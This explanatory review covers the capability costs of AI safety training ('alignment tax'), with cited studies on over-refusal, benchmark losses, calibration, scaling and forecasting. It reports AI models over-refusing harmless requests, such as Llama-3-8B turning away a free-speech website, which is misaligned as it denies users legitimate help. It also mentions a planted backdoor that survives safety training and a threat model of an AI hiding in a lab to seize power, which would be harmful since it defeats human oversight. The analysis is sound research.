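# When the cost of AI safety measures shrank or reversed: the recorded cases and what they imply for forecasts

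## What a safety cost is and when it counts as having shrunk

A safety cost is any ability, usefulness or computation that an AI system loses because its developers made it safer. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to stop a frozen program because the request contains the word "kill", or a model may solve fewer mathematics problems after being trained to refuse requests for bomb recipes. Researchers also call such a loss a "safety tax" or an "alignment tax", where alignment means making a system act as people intend. These losses give developers a reason to leave safety measures out. Some of these costs later shrank and a few turned into gains, which raises the question of whether future ones will do the same.

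### How developers make a language model, and where safety enters

Most of the recorded cases concern large language models. A developer first trains a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both occur on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called this prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

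Their remedy, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, had three steps. First, they hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data is called fine-tuning. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads the answers in this step, so the language model is trained on predictions of human judgement, which can be wrong. The second and third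 steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers can add safety measures at any of these points. They can remove harmful documents from the original text or add new documents to it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes mixing synthetic documents into the ordinary training data. Developers can also put refusals among the example answers, or tell the contractors to rank dangerous answers low. After training, they can write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. They can also run a safety classifier alongside the model. This is a separate and usually smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

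### The forms a cost takes

The most visible cost is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the stock example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a large audit of open models, reports more serious cases. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused to help set up a debate website focused on free speech. When a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, the model responded by refusing to produce discriminatory content.

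Lower benchmark scores are easier to count. Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team, gives the usual definition in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: if a model scores Z on some ability before alignment and a lower Z′ after it, the difference is a performance tax on that ability. Scores often fall because of forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model learns something new. A score can also fall while the skill remains, because the model refuses some of the test questions or answers in a format that the scoring program does not recognise. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treats the whole tax as a forgetting problem, which is therefore too broad as a general rule.

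The remaining form is extra computation. Leike proposes expressing lost performance in this form too, by measuring how much more computation the aligned model needs when answering to get from Z′ back to Z. If developers must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If they must generate four answers for one task in ten, average computation rises by 30%. (Leike writes 40%, which counts all four answers rather than the three additional ones.) This percentage translates directly into money, and Leike thinks even 10% could be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor.

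He also counts staff, labelling and delay, which are costs to the developer that don't show up in the model. He roughly guesses that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to make as GPT-3 did to develop. The process took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its data and code. *Alignment Pretraining* likewise counts the difficulty of fitting a method into an existing training pipeline as part of the method's safety tax.

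### Where "alignment tax" comes from

A safety cost originally meant a delay. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an advanced AI would need extra code and testing, and that its builders could not do everything the fastest way. He proposed for debate that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cut every corner, or at least two years longer, whichever was less.

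The name *alignment tax* came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wiktionary traces its first recorded use to a talk he gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The published version, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), presents the tax as whatever someone gives up by insisting on an aligned system. According to a forum wiki's entry on the term, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero. At the other extreme, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none.

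Two years later, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax on tests in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They ran the same models with and without one of the mildest safety measures, a prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the small models did worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse. The paper presents these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", which covers gains as well as losses, and the researchers warn that stronger measures may carry a larger tax.

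Ouyang and colleagues then used the term for InstructGPT's lower scores on certain public language tests, and *Safety Tax* (2025) coined "safety tax" for the reasoning ability that models lost in safety training. "Tax" used to cover everything that slows a careful project, but it has narrowed to mean points lost on a benchmark. A paper's finding of no alignment tax may therefore be based only on benchmark scores.

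### The trade-off frontier

Refusals give the simplest example of how a smaller safety cost can mislead. Suppose Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Users complain, and the developer relaxes the model so that it refuses 85% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. Over-refusal has fallen by more than half, but 15 of every 100 harmful requests now succeed, up from 5. Without a new method, the developer has only moved along the trade-off frontier, the set of best combinations of safety and usefulness available with the methods of a given time. Now suppose a new training method produces a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. The frontier itself has shifted, because this model is as safe as Model A and refuses fewer harmless requests.

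Real results are rarely this clear. If the new method gave 92% and 4%, the model would beat the relaxed version but still be less safe than Model A. To settle such a case, evaluators can tune the new method until it again refuses 95% of harmful requests, then count the harmless ones it refuses. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between its own method and an older one, at equal safety on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On 1,000 harmless prompts chosen because they sound alarming, the model trained with the older method refused nearly all, while the one trained with the new method refused 66%.

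Al Hasan and Biswas plotted a frontier for 21 open models, measuring the share of harmless prompts each model refused and the share of harmful prompts it answered unsafely. On the test set OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely. Llama-3-8B did worse on both measures, at 11.12% and 0.30%, which puts it behind the frontier. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but answered 29.71% of harmful ones unsafely. Falcon-3-7B gave no unsafe answers but refused 9.47% of harmless prompts. Among Qwen, DeepSeek and Falcon, no model beats another on both measures, so all three can sit on the frontier. A developer whose model lies behind the frontier can reduce its safety cost by copying methods that others already use, so a smaller cost in one company's product is weak evidence that anyone has found a better trade-off.

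Nobody knows in general how far the frontier can move. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit for one well-defined version of the problem, the highest reward any method can reach if the model's output may drift only a given statistical distance from the starting model's. A simple method, generating many answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest, comes close to that limit. But the limit assumes an ideal reward model and a fixed starting model, so it does not cap what developers could do with a better starting model.

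### Five outcomes

When someone reports that a safety cost has fallen, one of five things may have happened. All figures in the table are invented. The first column of numbers gives refusals of harmful requests, then refusals of harmless ones.

| Outcome | Refusals, starting from Model A's 95% and 10% | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| The cost shrank at equal safety | 95% and 4% | Nothing |
| The cost reversed | 95% and 4% | A mathematics score is 72, against 70 for the same model without the safety measure |
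| Developers exchanged the cost for less safety | 85% and 4% | Nothing |
| The cost moved elsewhere | 95% and 4% | Each answer takes twice the computation |
| The cost stayed | 95% and 10% | Nothing |

Three of the rows have identical refusal figures and differ only in the last column. In a study that measured only refusals, all three would look like successes. Accepting less safety in exchange for fewer refusals is not necessarily a mistake. A developer may conclude that Model A was too cautious to begin with, and many users would agree. But it is still a trade, and it is not evidence about whether the next conflict between safety and usefulness will disappear.

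### What a sound comparison requires

To tell these outcomes apart, a study has to start both versions from the same base model. The 21 models in the audit came from companies with different data, networks and training methods, so the gap between Llama and Qwen cannot be used to measure either model's safety cost. The amount of training data matters too. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which proposes a way of making reasoning models safer, first compared its method with a rival, SafePath, that had used a much smaller training set. Its researchers then retrained SafePath on the same prompts as their own method, which still gave fewer harmful answers on average (4.50%, against 11.50% for SafePath).

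Both versions also have to be given the same tests in the same format. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports a case in which small changes to prompt layout moved one model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed their Lambada scores far more than the safety prompt did. Results can also vary by chance between training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a model were fine-tuned in the same way, and their harmfulness scores varied so widely that a team training only one copy might have drawn a different conclusion. A reported safety cost of one or two points from a single training run therefore deserves little weight.

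Safety and usefulness need to be measured together, because a model's refusal rate on harmless prompts doesn't predict how it treats harmful ones. Across the 21 audited models, over-refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). Airavata, a model built for Hindi, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still answered 11.70% of harmful ones unsafely. The measurements of harmful compliance are also less reliable. Al Hasan and Biswas had other language models grade the answers, and the graders agreed well on over-refusal but much less on what counted as harmful compliance.

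The hardest part of measuring a safety cost is choosing the right baseline. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, the model refused 66% of alarming but harmless prompts after the new training, but it had already refused 53% before, so the method's own cost was 13 points. The same model before safety training is a better baseline than zero, but it is still flawed because any further training can disturb a model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that harmless fine-tuning had made models less safe. To find out why, its researchers also fine-tuned a model on its own answers, which repeated the process without the new content. That model was much less harmful than those trained on new content, so most of the damage came from the content. A study of safety costs can use the same kind of control.

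Comparing a safety-trained model with a raw base model can instead make the safety cost look too small. People much prefer InstructGPT to GPT-3, but RLHF taught it to be helpful as well as harmless, and the gain from the helpfulness training can hide a loss from the safety training. The fair comparison is with a model trained with equal effort but no safety objective. OpenAI has built such models, including a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its developers filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the fine-tuning data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. The safety cost is the helpful-only model's score minus the safety-trained model's score on the same test. If the result is negative, the cost has reversed.

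## Three views on whether safety costs last

Some researchers expect safety costs to shrink as methods improve, and expect a few of them to turn into gains. Others think part of the cost is inherent in the safety measure, so better methods can reduce the cost but not eliminate it. A third view is that the cost depends on how capable and dangerous a system is, so it could be low today and high later.

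### Costs as a sign of immature methods

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, Berg and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that safety costs can turn negative. They argue that companies and governments are putting so much money into more capable AI that a safety plan which ignores this pressure won't work. A measure that makes a product worse depends on the developer's goodwill, and a rival without goodwill gains by leaving it out. But if a measure makes the product better, even a developer who cares nothing about safety has to adopt it or lose customers. On this argument, a negative cost would be better than the zero cost that the forum wiki treats as the best possible.

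This shows only that such a measure would be desirable. As evidence that one can exist, Berg and colleagues cite RLHF, which made models less toxic and much better at conversation and everyday tasks. Every major developer uses RLHF, and Berg and colleagues doubt that concern about human extinction is the reason. They add that GPT-4 is far more useful and far better aligned than its base model, but this comparison, like the one between InstructGPT and GPT-3, doesn't separate the effects of helpfulness training from those of safety training. Their other example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose gains in ability and safety they credit to rewarding each step of its reasoning, though a commenter noted that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied this in its documentation.

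They claim that some techniques "shift the entire tradeoff curve", though developers still have to choose between a little more safety and a little more performance. They doubt that RLHF will work on much more capable systems and place more hope in designs based on human social thinking, such as an agent whose goals include other people's welfare. They call the idea of negative costs "fairly speculative and optimistic".

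Their sequel, *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), argues that costs should fall over time, as they did for solar power. Solar cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now costs less than $0.30, thanks to research, government support and larger production. The essay predicts a similar path for alignment and lists ten papers as early evidence, but some of them are weak support. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* presents a method that reduces a performance loss but doesn't produce a gain. Another paper describes a model that improves its plans by recombining its own drafts, which is hardly a safety measure. A better example is Aligner, a small model that corrects a larger one's answers and makes them both more helpful and less harmful. The essay also asks governments to offer grants and computing credits to companies that adopt good alignment methods. Solar power needed similar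 help, but companies would not need it to adopt a measure that already paid for itself.

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion without relying on technical progress. It argues that models have many separate abilities, some with no commercial value, and that a constraint can be what makes a model valuable. A base model can produce a far wider range of text than a model trained with RLHF, but most of that text is useless to a customer. Nobody today would pay extra for an AI that plans billions of years ahead, so removing that ability costs almost nothing. The essay's market argument has held up less well. It predicted that the race between Google and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI would settle into a slow oligopoly that could afford small taxes. Two years later, Berg and colleagues were writing about a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek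 and a $500 billion American computing project called Stargate.

The adoption argument also assumes that developers choose safety measures by weighing each one's cost against the safety it provides. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that they may not. For instance, a company that adds a measure only because a law requires it would have added it even at twice the cost.

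### Costs that no method removes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He pictures each trade-off as a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. His examples are ordinary decisions about running a powerful system:

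- A developer can test the system for longer before release, but the staff and computers doing the testing are then not building the next system.
- People can check each plan before the AI carries it out, which makes the AI slower and rules out plans that nobody understands.
- The AI can do more with money, spare computers and open internet access, and it can also do more damage.
- An AI that follows laws and customs very cautiously will pass up some actions that would have worked well.

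Byrnes accepts that some testing also helps capability, because developers learn how their system behaves. The trade-off begins when they test more than that. Suppose a product is worth 80 to its developer if released untested, 100 after one month of testing, and 94 after six months because of the delay. Six months of testing leaves the developer 14 better off than no testing, but 6 worse off than one month, the most profitable choice. Berg and Byrnes could both be right about this product, since they use different baselines.

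Byrnes also argues against people who reject a safety proposal because it has a dial between safety and capability. He would reject a proposal only if an unsafe AI could do things that a safe one never could, even with more time and money, and the safe one would also be too weak to take over safety research. For every other proposal he asks how large the cost is, since more developers will accept a cost of 0.1% than one of 80%. Some people will refuse even a low cost, so he also wants laws or agreements, and dials whose settings outsiders can check.

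In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) gives a mathematical account of which safety costs are inherent. A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in that space. Safety training moves the point in the safety direction, which leaves a capability unchanged if its direction is at a right angle to the safety direction. Young defines the tax rate for a capability as the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 at 90°, 0.25 at 60° and 1 at 0°. A developer who keeps the capability unchanged can still get √(1 − rate) of the possible safety gain, or about 87% at a rate of 0.25.

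The rate has two parts. The first comes from crowding. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap by accident. If the overlaps are random, this part is on average the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the number of dimensions. With 50 such capabilities, it is 0.05 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 5,000. The second part comes from the tasks themselves and doesn't shrink as the model gains dimensions. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader's beliefs and feelings as manipulation does. Knowledge of advanced chemistry also overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. On this account, the cost of safety shrinks for some capabilities, as the optimists expect, but lasts for others, as the pessimists expect.

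Young's paper wrongly describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so two directions that point the same way also have a rate of 1, and by Young's own equations safety and capability then rise together. The rate therefore measures how closely the two are linked, but not whether improving one harms or helps the other. Young also notes that existing results fit the theory without confirming it, and that the theory describes average behaviour, not deliberate attacks, for which the loss of capability is probably larger.

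### Is zero the floor?

The strongest objection to negative costs came from a commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, who wrote that RLHF makes models more useful because raters reward helpfulness along with harmlessness. If they rewarded helpfulness alone, the model would probably be at least as capable. More generally, the safe models a developer could build are a subset of all the models it could build, so the most useful safe model can at best equal the most useful model overall. The safety cost is the difference in usefulness between the two, so it can be zero but never negative.

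The logic is sound, but it assumes that developers already know every method, when in fact they know only those that someone has invented. If safety researchers discover a technique that also improves the product, developers who adopt it end up with a better model than they would otherwise have built. Berg and colleagues reply similarly. They distinguish techniques that can serve either safety or capability, depending on how a developer applies them, from techniques that inherently improve both, and they put RLHF in the second group.

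RLHF made models more useful as well as safer, but this negative cost may not last. A developer can keep the useful part of the technique and drop the refusals, as OpenAI did when it built a helpful-only GPT-4o. Once a safety technique is public, developers who want only usefulness can do the same. Their models improve, which raises the baseline for comparison, and the cost of the remaining safety measures returns to zero or more.

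A reversal in the cost of safety lasts where users want the safety property for themselves. An AI that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, as another commenter put it, and customers have no reason to buy a version that follows instructions less well. But a refusal to help write a fraudulent email protects the victim and does nothing for the customer who asked for it. The argument that safety costs cannot fall below some minimum is therefore strongest for measures that protect people other than the user.

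Another comment concerned what else the money could have bought. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a safety technique and its model gains two points on a test, while the same sum spent on ordinary training would have gained five. The model has improved, but it scores three points lower than it could have. Berg and colleagues answer that for some abilities the safety technique may be the better investment. On a separate point, they concede that safety research can make today's products more useful while a safe version of some far more powerful AI remains harder to build than a dangerous one.

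### Costs that depend on capability and danger

In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems have a solution that developers can keep applying with little extra effort. Fire-resistant materials, for example, work in much larger buildings than builders first had in mind. Other problems keep growing with the technology, as in computer security, where each new kind of system gives attackers new ways in. Many problems combine the two, requiring a large initial solution and then a smaller amount of continuing work.

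To compare such cases, he measures both capability and safety by the resources they require. The safety tax is the total that people must invest to avert the danger, divided by the total they have invested in capability. A tax of 10% therefore means that safety requires a tenth of the resources invested in capability, not that a system loses ten points on a benchmark.

Two hypothetical technologies show how differently the safety tax can develop. In the first, developers have spent 10 units on capability and need 1 unit of safety work, a tax of 10%. By 100 units of capability spending, the tax has risen to 30%, because they need 30 units of safety work and are still looking for a solution. They then find one that costs almost nothing to apply. The safety total stays at 30, so the tax falls to 3% at 1,000 units of capability spending and 0.3% at 10,000.

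The other technology starts with the lower safety tax. It needs 0.1 units of safety work at 10 units of capability spending (a 1% tax) and 10 units at 100 (10%), so anyone who measured only this far would have judged it the easier of the two to keep safe. At 1,000 units, it is powerful enough to be very dangerous and nobody yet understands how to control it, so the total safety work needed jumps to 800 units, or 80%. As research catches up, the tax falls to 20% at 10,000 units and 5% at 100,000, where it stays.

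Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to typically peak partway through a technology's development. The tax starts low because a weak technology can do little harm. Once the technology is fully mature, there is nothing more to discover, so developers pay only for routine precautions. In between, they must pay for both precautions and the research to work out what those should be. He thinks the height of the peak matters most for whether competing developers will agree to pay, followed by how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. He allows that the curve could have several peaks, or none above its final level. His model treats capability and safety as single quantities, which he admits they are not, and leaves out safety work that can begin only once a certain kind of system exists.

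In a follow-up, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), he applies the idea to AI and to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He puts the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI is somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. Below that level, an AI would struggle to take power. Setting up a rival laboratory in secret would take an enormous amount of computing, and if the AI hid inside an existing laboratory, staff would be looking for it. Well above that level, AI systems and people should have worked out much of the general theory of supervising smarter systems.

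The middle period is also when AI may speed up capability research much more than safety research, because capability progress is easier to score automatically and AI systems learn fastest where they can check their results. If it does, AI progress itself will raise the safety tax. Solar power has no such feedback, because solar panels do not help design later panels.

Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture, and its most doubtful part is the decline after the peak. The decline depends on AI systems that can judge which research directions are safe, which nobody can fully settle by experiment. One reader, Will Aldred, gave a 30 to 40% chance that a superintelligent AI would be competent at philosophy without special effort by its developers, even if it was trying to do what they wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that his argument needs a narrower skill, reasoning well about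 questions that have factual answers but can't be tested. Developers could train that skill on questions whose answers they already know.

A high peak cost need not make everything an AI does expensive. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) suggests that developers could reserve costly, very safe agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If those agents cost ten times as much as ordinary ones and handled 1% of equally sized tasks, the total bill would rise by 9%. To save this money, developers would have to recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand, and people who do such work for good reasons would still bear the full cost.

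### The facts that would decide between them

Model size is the easiest of the disputed factors to study. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across a family of models that differ only in size. If the tax keeps falling, the overlap was accidental and larger models will remove it. If it levels off above zero, the tax is built in. However, larger models also have more capabilities, and if these grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, even the accidental part of the tax stops shrinking.

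In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured something closer to Cotton-Barratt's tax, the effort needed to reach a fixed level of safety. He assumes that this effort grows as a power of model size. If the exponent is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model, and if it is above 1, the effort takes a growing share of the budget. For small text classifiers under attack, the exponent was 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much computation for its defence. In a pilot on open language models with up to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting the risky dispositions that models stated. The result for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was too uncertain to classify. Safety training quickly removed a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, when Canale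 knew the trigger, but when he trained without that knowledge, the backdoor survived in four of the five model sizes.

These results support the optimists on some risks but don't settle the question for others, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models. He also proves that results from small models can be misleading when the effort needed to address different risks grows at different rates. Suppose one risk needs 10 × N^0.5 units of effort and another needs 0.1 × N^1.2, where N is the size of the model. The second risk accounts for 1% of the total effort at N = 1 and more than half at N = 1,000, and its share keeps growing as N increases.

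Improvements in safety methods are hard to interpret as evidence of whether costs will last. If costs exist because the methods are immature, new techniques should keep lowering them without reducing safety, and measures that users value should sometimes produce gains. If part of the cost is built in, it should stop falling before it reaches zero. But a cost can also stop falling because nobody has found the next technique yet, so it begins to look permanent only after many failed attempts to reduce it.

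New kinds of model test whether earlier solutions still work. Developers had already learned to limit the losses from safety training in ordinary chatbots. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, then lost some reasoning ability in the safety training that *Safety Tax* describes. A quick repair would fit Berg's view. If each new kind of model needs a more expensive repair than the last, computer security is a better comparison than fireproofing.

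Cotton-Barratt's view differs most from the optimistic one in that he expects the necessary safety work to increase as systems become able to do more harm, even while developers get better at each particular task. The relevant evidence is what happens to legitimate users in fields such as biology and computer security once a model knows enough to help an attacker. A falling rate of refusals on harmless questions doesn't test his view, because those questions were never dangerous.

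The solved cases may also be atypical. Researchers are more likely to publish a repair that worked than one that failed, and developers have most reason to repair faults that annoy paying customers, such as over-refusal. They have less reason to repair a hidden backdoor, which customers may never notice.

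## Does the cost to general ability fade as models grow?

Researchers first saw safety training clearly improve general ability, instead of reducing it, when they compared models of different sizes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to seven language models at Anthropic, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The small models lost ability, while the two largest gained some. If size alone explains this, developers can expect the loss to disappear as they build larger models, but if better data or methods explain it, the loss could return whenever those change.

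### The first clear reversal

Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers to talk to the models and choose between two possible answers at each turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as advice on robbing a bank, and picked the more harmful answer so that the researchers could train against it. The researchers used these choices to build a preference model, their name for the reward model in RLHF, and used it to train each language model.

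They tested the models before and after RLHF on question answering, common sense, trivia and story completion. They used both zero-shot tests, in which the model receives only the question, and few-shot tests, in which it first receives several solved examples. RLHF lowered the small models' average zero-shot score but raised it for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, which improved on every zero-shot test except TriviaQA. The two large models' few-shot scores stayed about the same.

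Solved examples show a base model what kind of answer a test requires, and RLHF seems to have made some of those examples unnecessary for the large models. It probably added little knowledge, since their advantage vanished once the base models had examples too. Bai and colleagues point out that a fully helpful model should do as well without examples as a base model does with them, and that their models fell far short of this. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap.

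The researchers found the same pattern in programming. They took models that had received extra training on Python code and gave them the ordinary RLHF training, which contained almost no code. On HumanEval, which tests whether a model can complete short functions that run correctly, the small models got worse and the larger ones improved. The 52-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the version without RLHF even when each had up to 100 attempts at a problem. But the gain was modest, and showing the version without RLHF a couple of code examples worked slightly better.

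Bai and colleagues think large models kept their abilities because they are less prone to forgetting. They also mention a simpler possibility, that nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The preference model was therefore trained on little text like that produced by small models, and its scores may have been a poor guide for training them. In that case, some of the small models' loss of ability came from unsuitable data.

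As with InstructGPT, the comparison with raw base models makes the result look better than it is. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred models trained only to be helpful over models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Harmlessness training therefore still reduced helpfulness, a loss the ability tests did not detect. The researchers attribute this partly to their data, which trained the models to avoid harmful requests but rarely included constructive answers to them. The conflict between the two goals shrank as models grew. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training the preference model, its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters and by 1.5% at 52 billion.

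Bai and colleagues warn in a footnote that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones. The warning matters because outside researchers often work with models such as Llama-3-8B, which is below the roughly 10 billion parameters at which they stopped seeing a loss of general ability. Similarly, a result at 52 billion parameters may not hold for much larger models.

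### Do larger models forget less?

The main support for the forgetting explanation is *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022). It found that large pretrained image and text networks resisted forgetting much better than networks trained from scratch, and that resistance grew with the size of the model and of its pretraining dataset. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ramasesh and colleagues suggested that larger networks store different things in directions that overlap less. Young's account of crowding predicts the same effect.

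Later work on language models partly supports this. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones retained more. Mixing some of the pretraining data into finetuning also reduced the loss. However, a smaller loss in a large model can still represent more computation, because each bit of its progress took more computation to achieve.

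Larger models may also forget less because they receive less new training for their size. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) measured forgetting in Pythia, a family of research models that share the same training data. Prediction error on old material rose by 3.1 nats (a unit of information) in a model with 160 million parameters and by 0.10 in one with 12 billion. But the larger models had seen far fewer new words per parameter. Forgetting reappeared when the researchers trained for longer, and they concluded that forgetting at scale is "deferred rather than absent".

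The cost may also have faded in Anthropic's larger models because they received less RLHF training for their size. Bai and colleagues describe one set of about 500,000 prompts for RLHF. If every model trained on a similar number of them, the largest received about 4,000 times less new material per parameter than the smallest. If so, a developer who trains a large model much more heavily might see the cost return.

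Other comparisons found no benefit from size. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models of every size had to give up earlier skills to reach high accuracy on a set of science questions, although the larger ones started from a higher level. That experiment trained models to imitate example answers, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *CapTrack* (2026) tested many abilities after various kinds of further training and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. One exception was citing sources, where small models lost more. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) mentions a case from earlier experiments in which longer training removed the advantage of size. Larger models often forget less, but nobody can count on this without knowing how much further training the models will receive.

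### GPT-4 kept its exam scores and lost calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports a test of a more capable model. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams written for people, before and after RLHF, which included training to refuse dangerous requests. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, though scores rose on some exams and fell on others. RLHF therefore had almost no effect on the average exam score of a leading model, but the result cannot show a trend with model size because OpenAI did not disclose how large GPT-4 is.

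A model that loses 30 correct answers and gains 30 others keeps the same score, so an unchanged average can hide forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts losses and gains separately. Base models that were fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning showed low to moderate forgetting and larger gains in mathematics and logic. OpenAI's average doesn't show whether something similar happened in GPT-4.

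GPT-4 did lose calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by comparing the probability the model assigned to each option with how often options given that probability were correct. Before the later training, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Afterwards the match was significantly worse, so users had less reason to rely on the model's confidence in an answer.

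Two comparisons of other models show the same loss of calibration. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) traced most of the damage to instruction tuning, the step in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and found that RLHF after that step did little further harm. Calibration also improved with model size during pretraining, so a larger model starts out better calibrated but can still lose calibration later.

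Newer models can be better calibrated than older ones even if training still worsens their calibration. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time on answers it gave with similar confidence. The comparison doesn't measure how much calibration each model lost in training.

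Developers do not seem to have solved the problem since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even where they improve accuracy. Its general claim relies on OpenAI's older work, but it also cites a 2026 finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. The paper attributes much of the problem to incentives. Most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The loss therefore comes from post-training in general, and harmlessness training may have little to do with it. It still makes models less safe, because a person using one for medical advice needs to know when it is unsure.

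### When truthfulness and reasoning rise together

Some conflicts between desirable properties appear before any safety training. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. Amin treats HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, as a measure of reasoning. Across eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989, so models that did better on HellaSwag almost always did worse on TruthfulQA. Among models above 7 billion parameters in the Llama, Falcon and OPT families, the correlation was above +0.78. Across all 63 models, it was +0.682.

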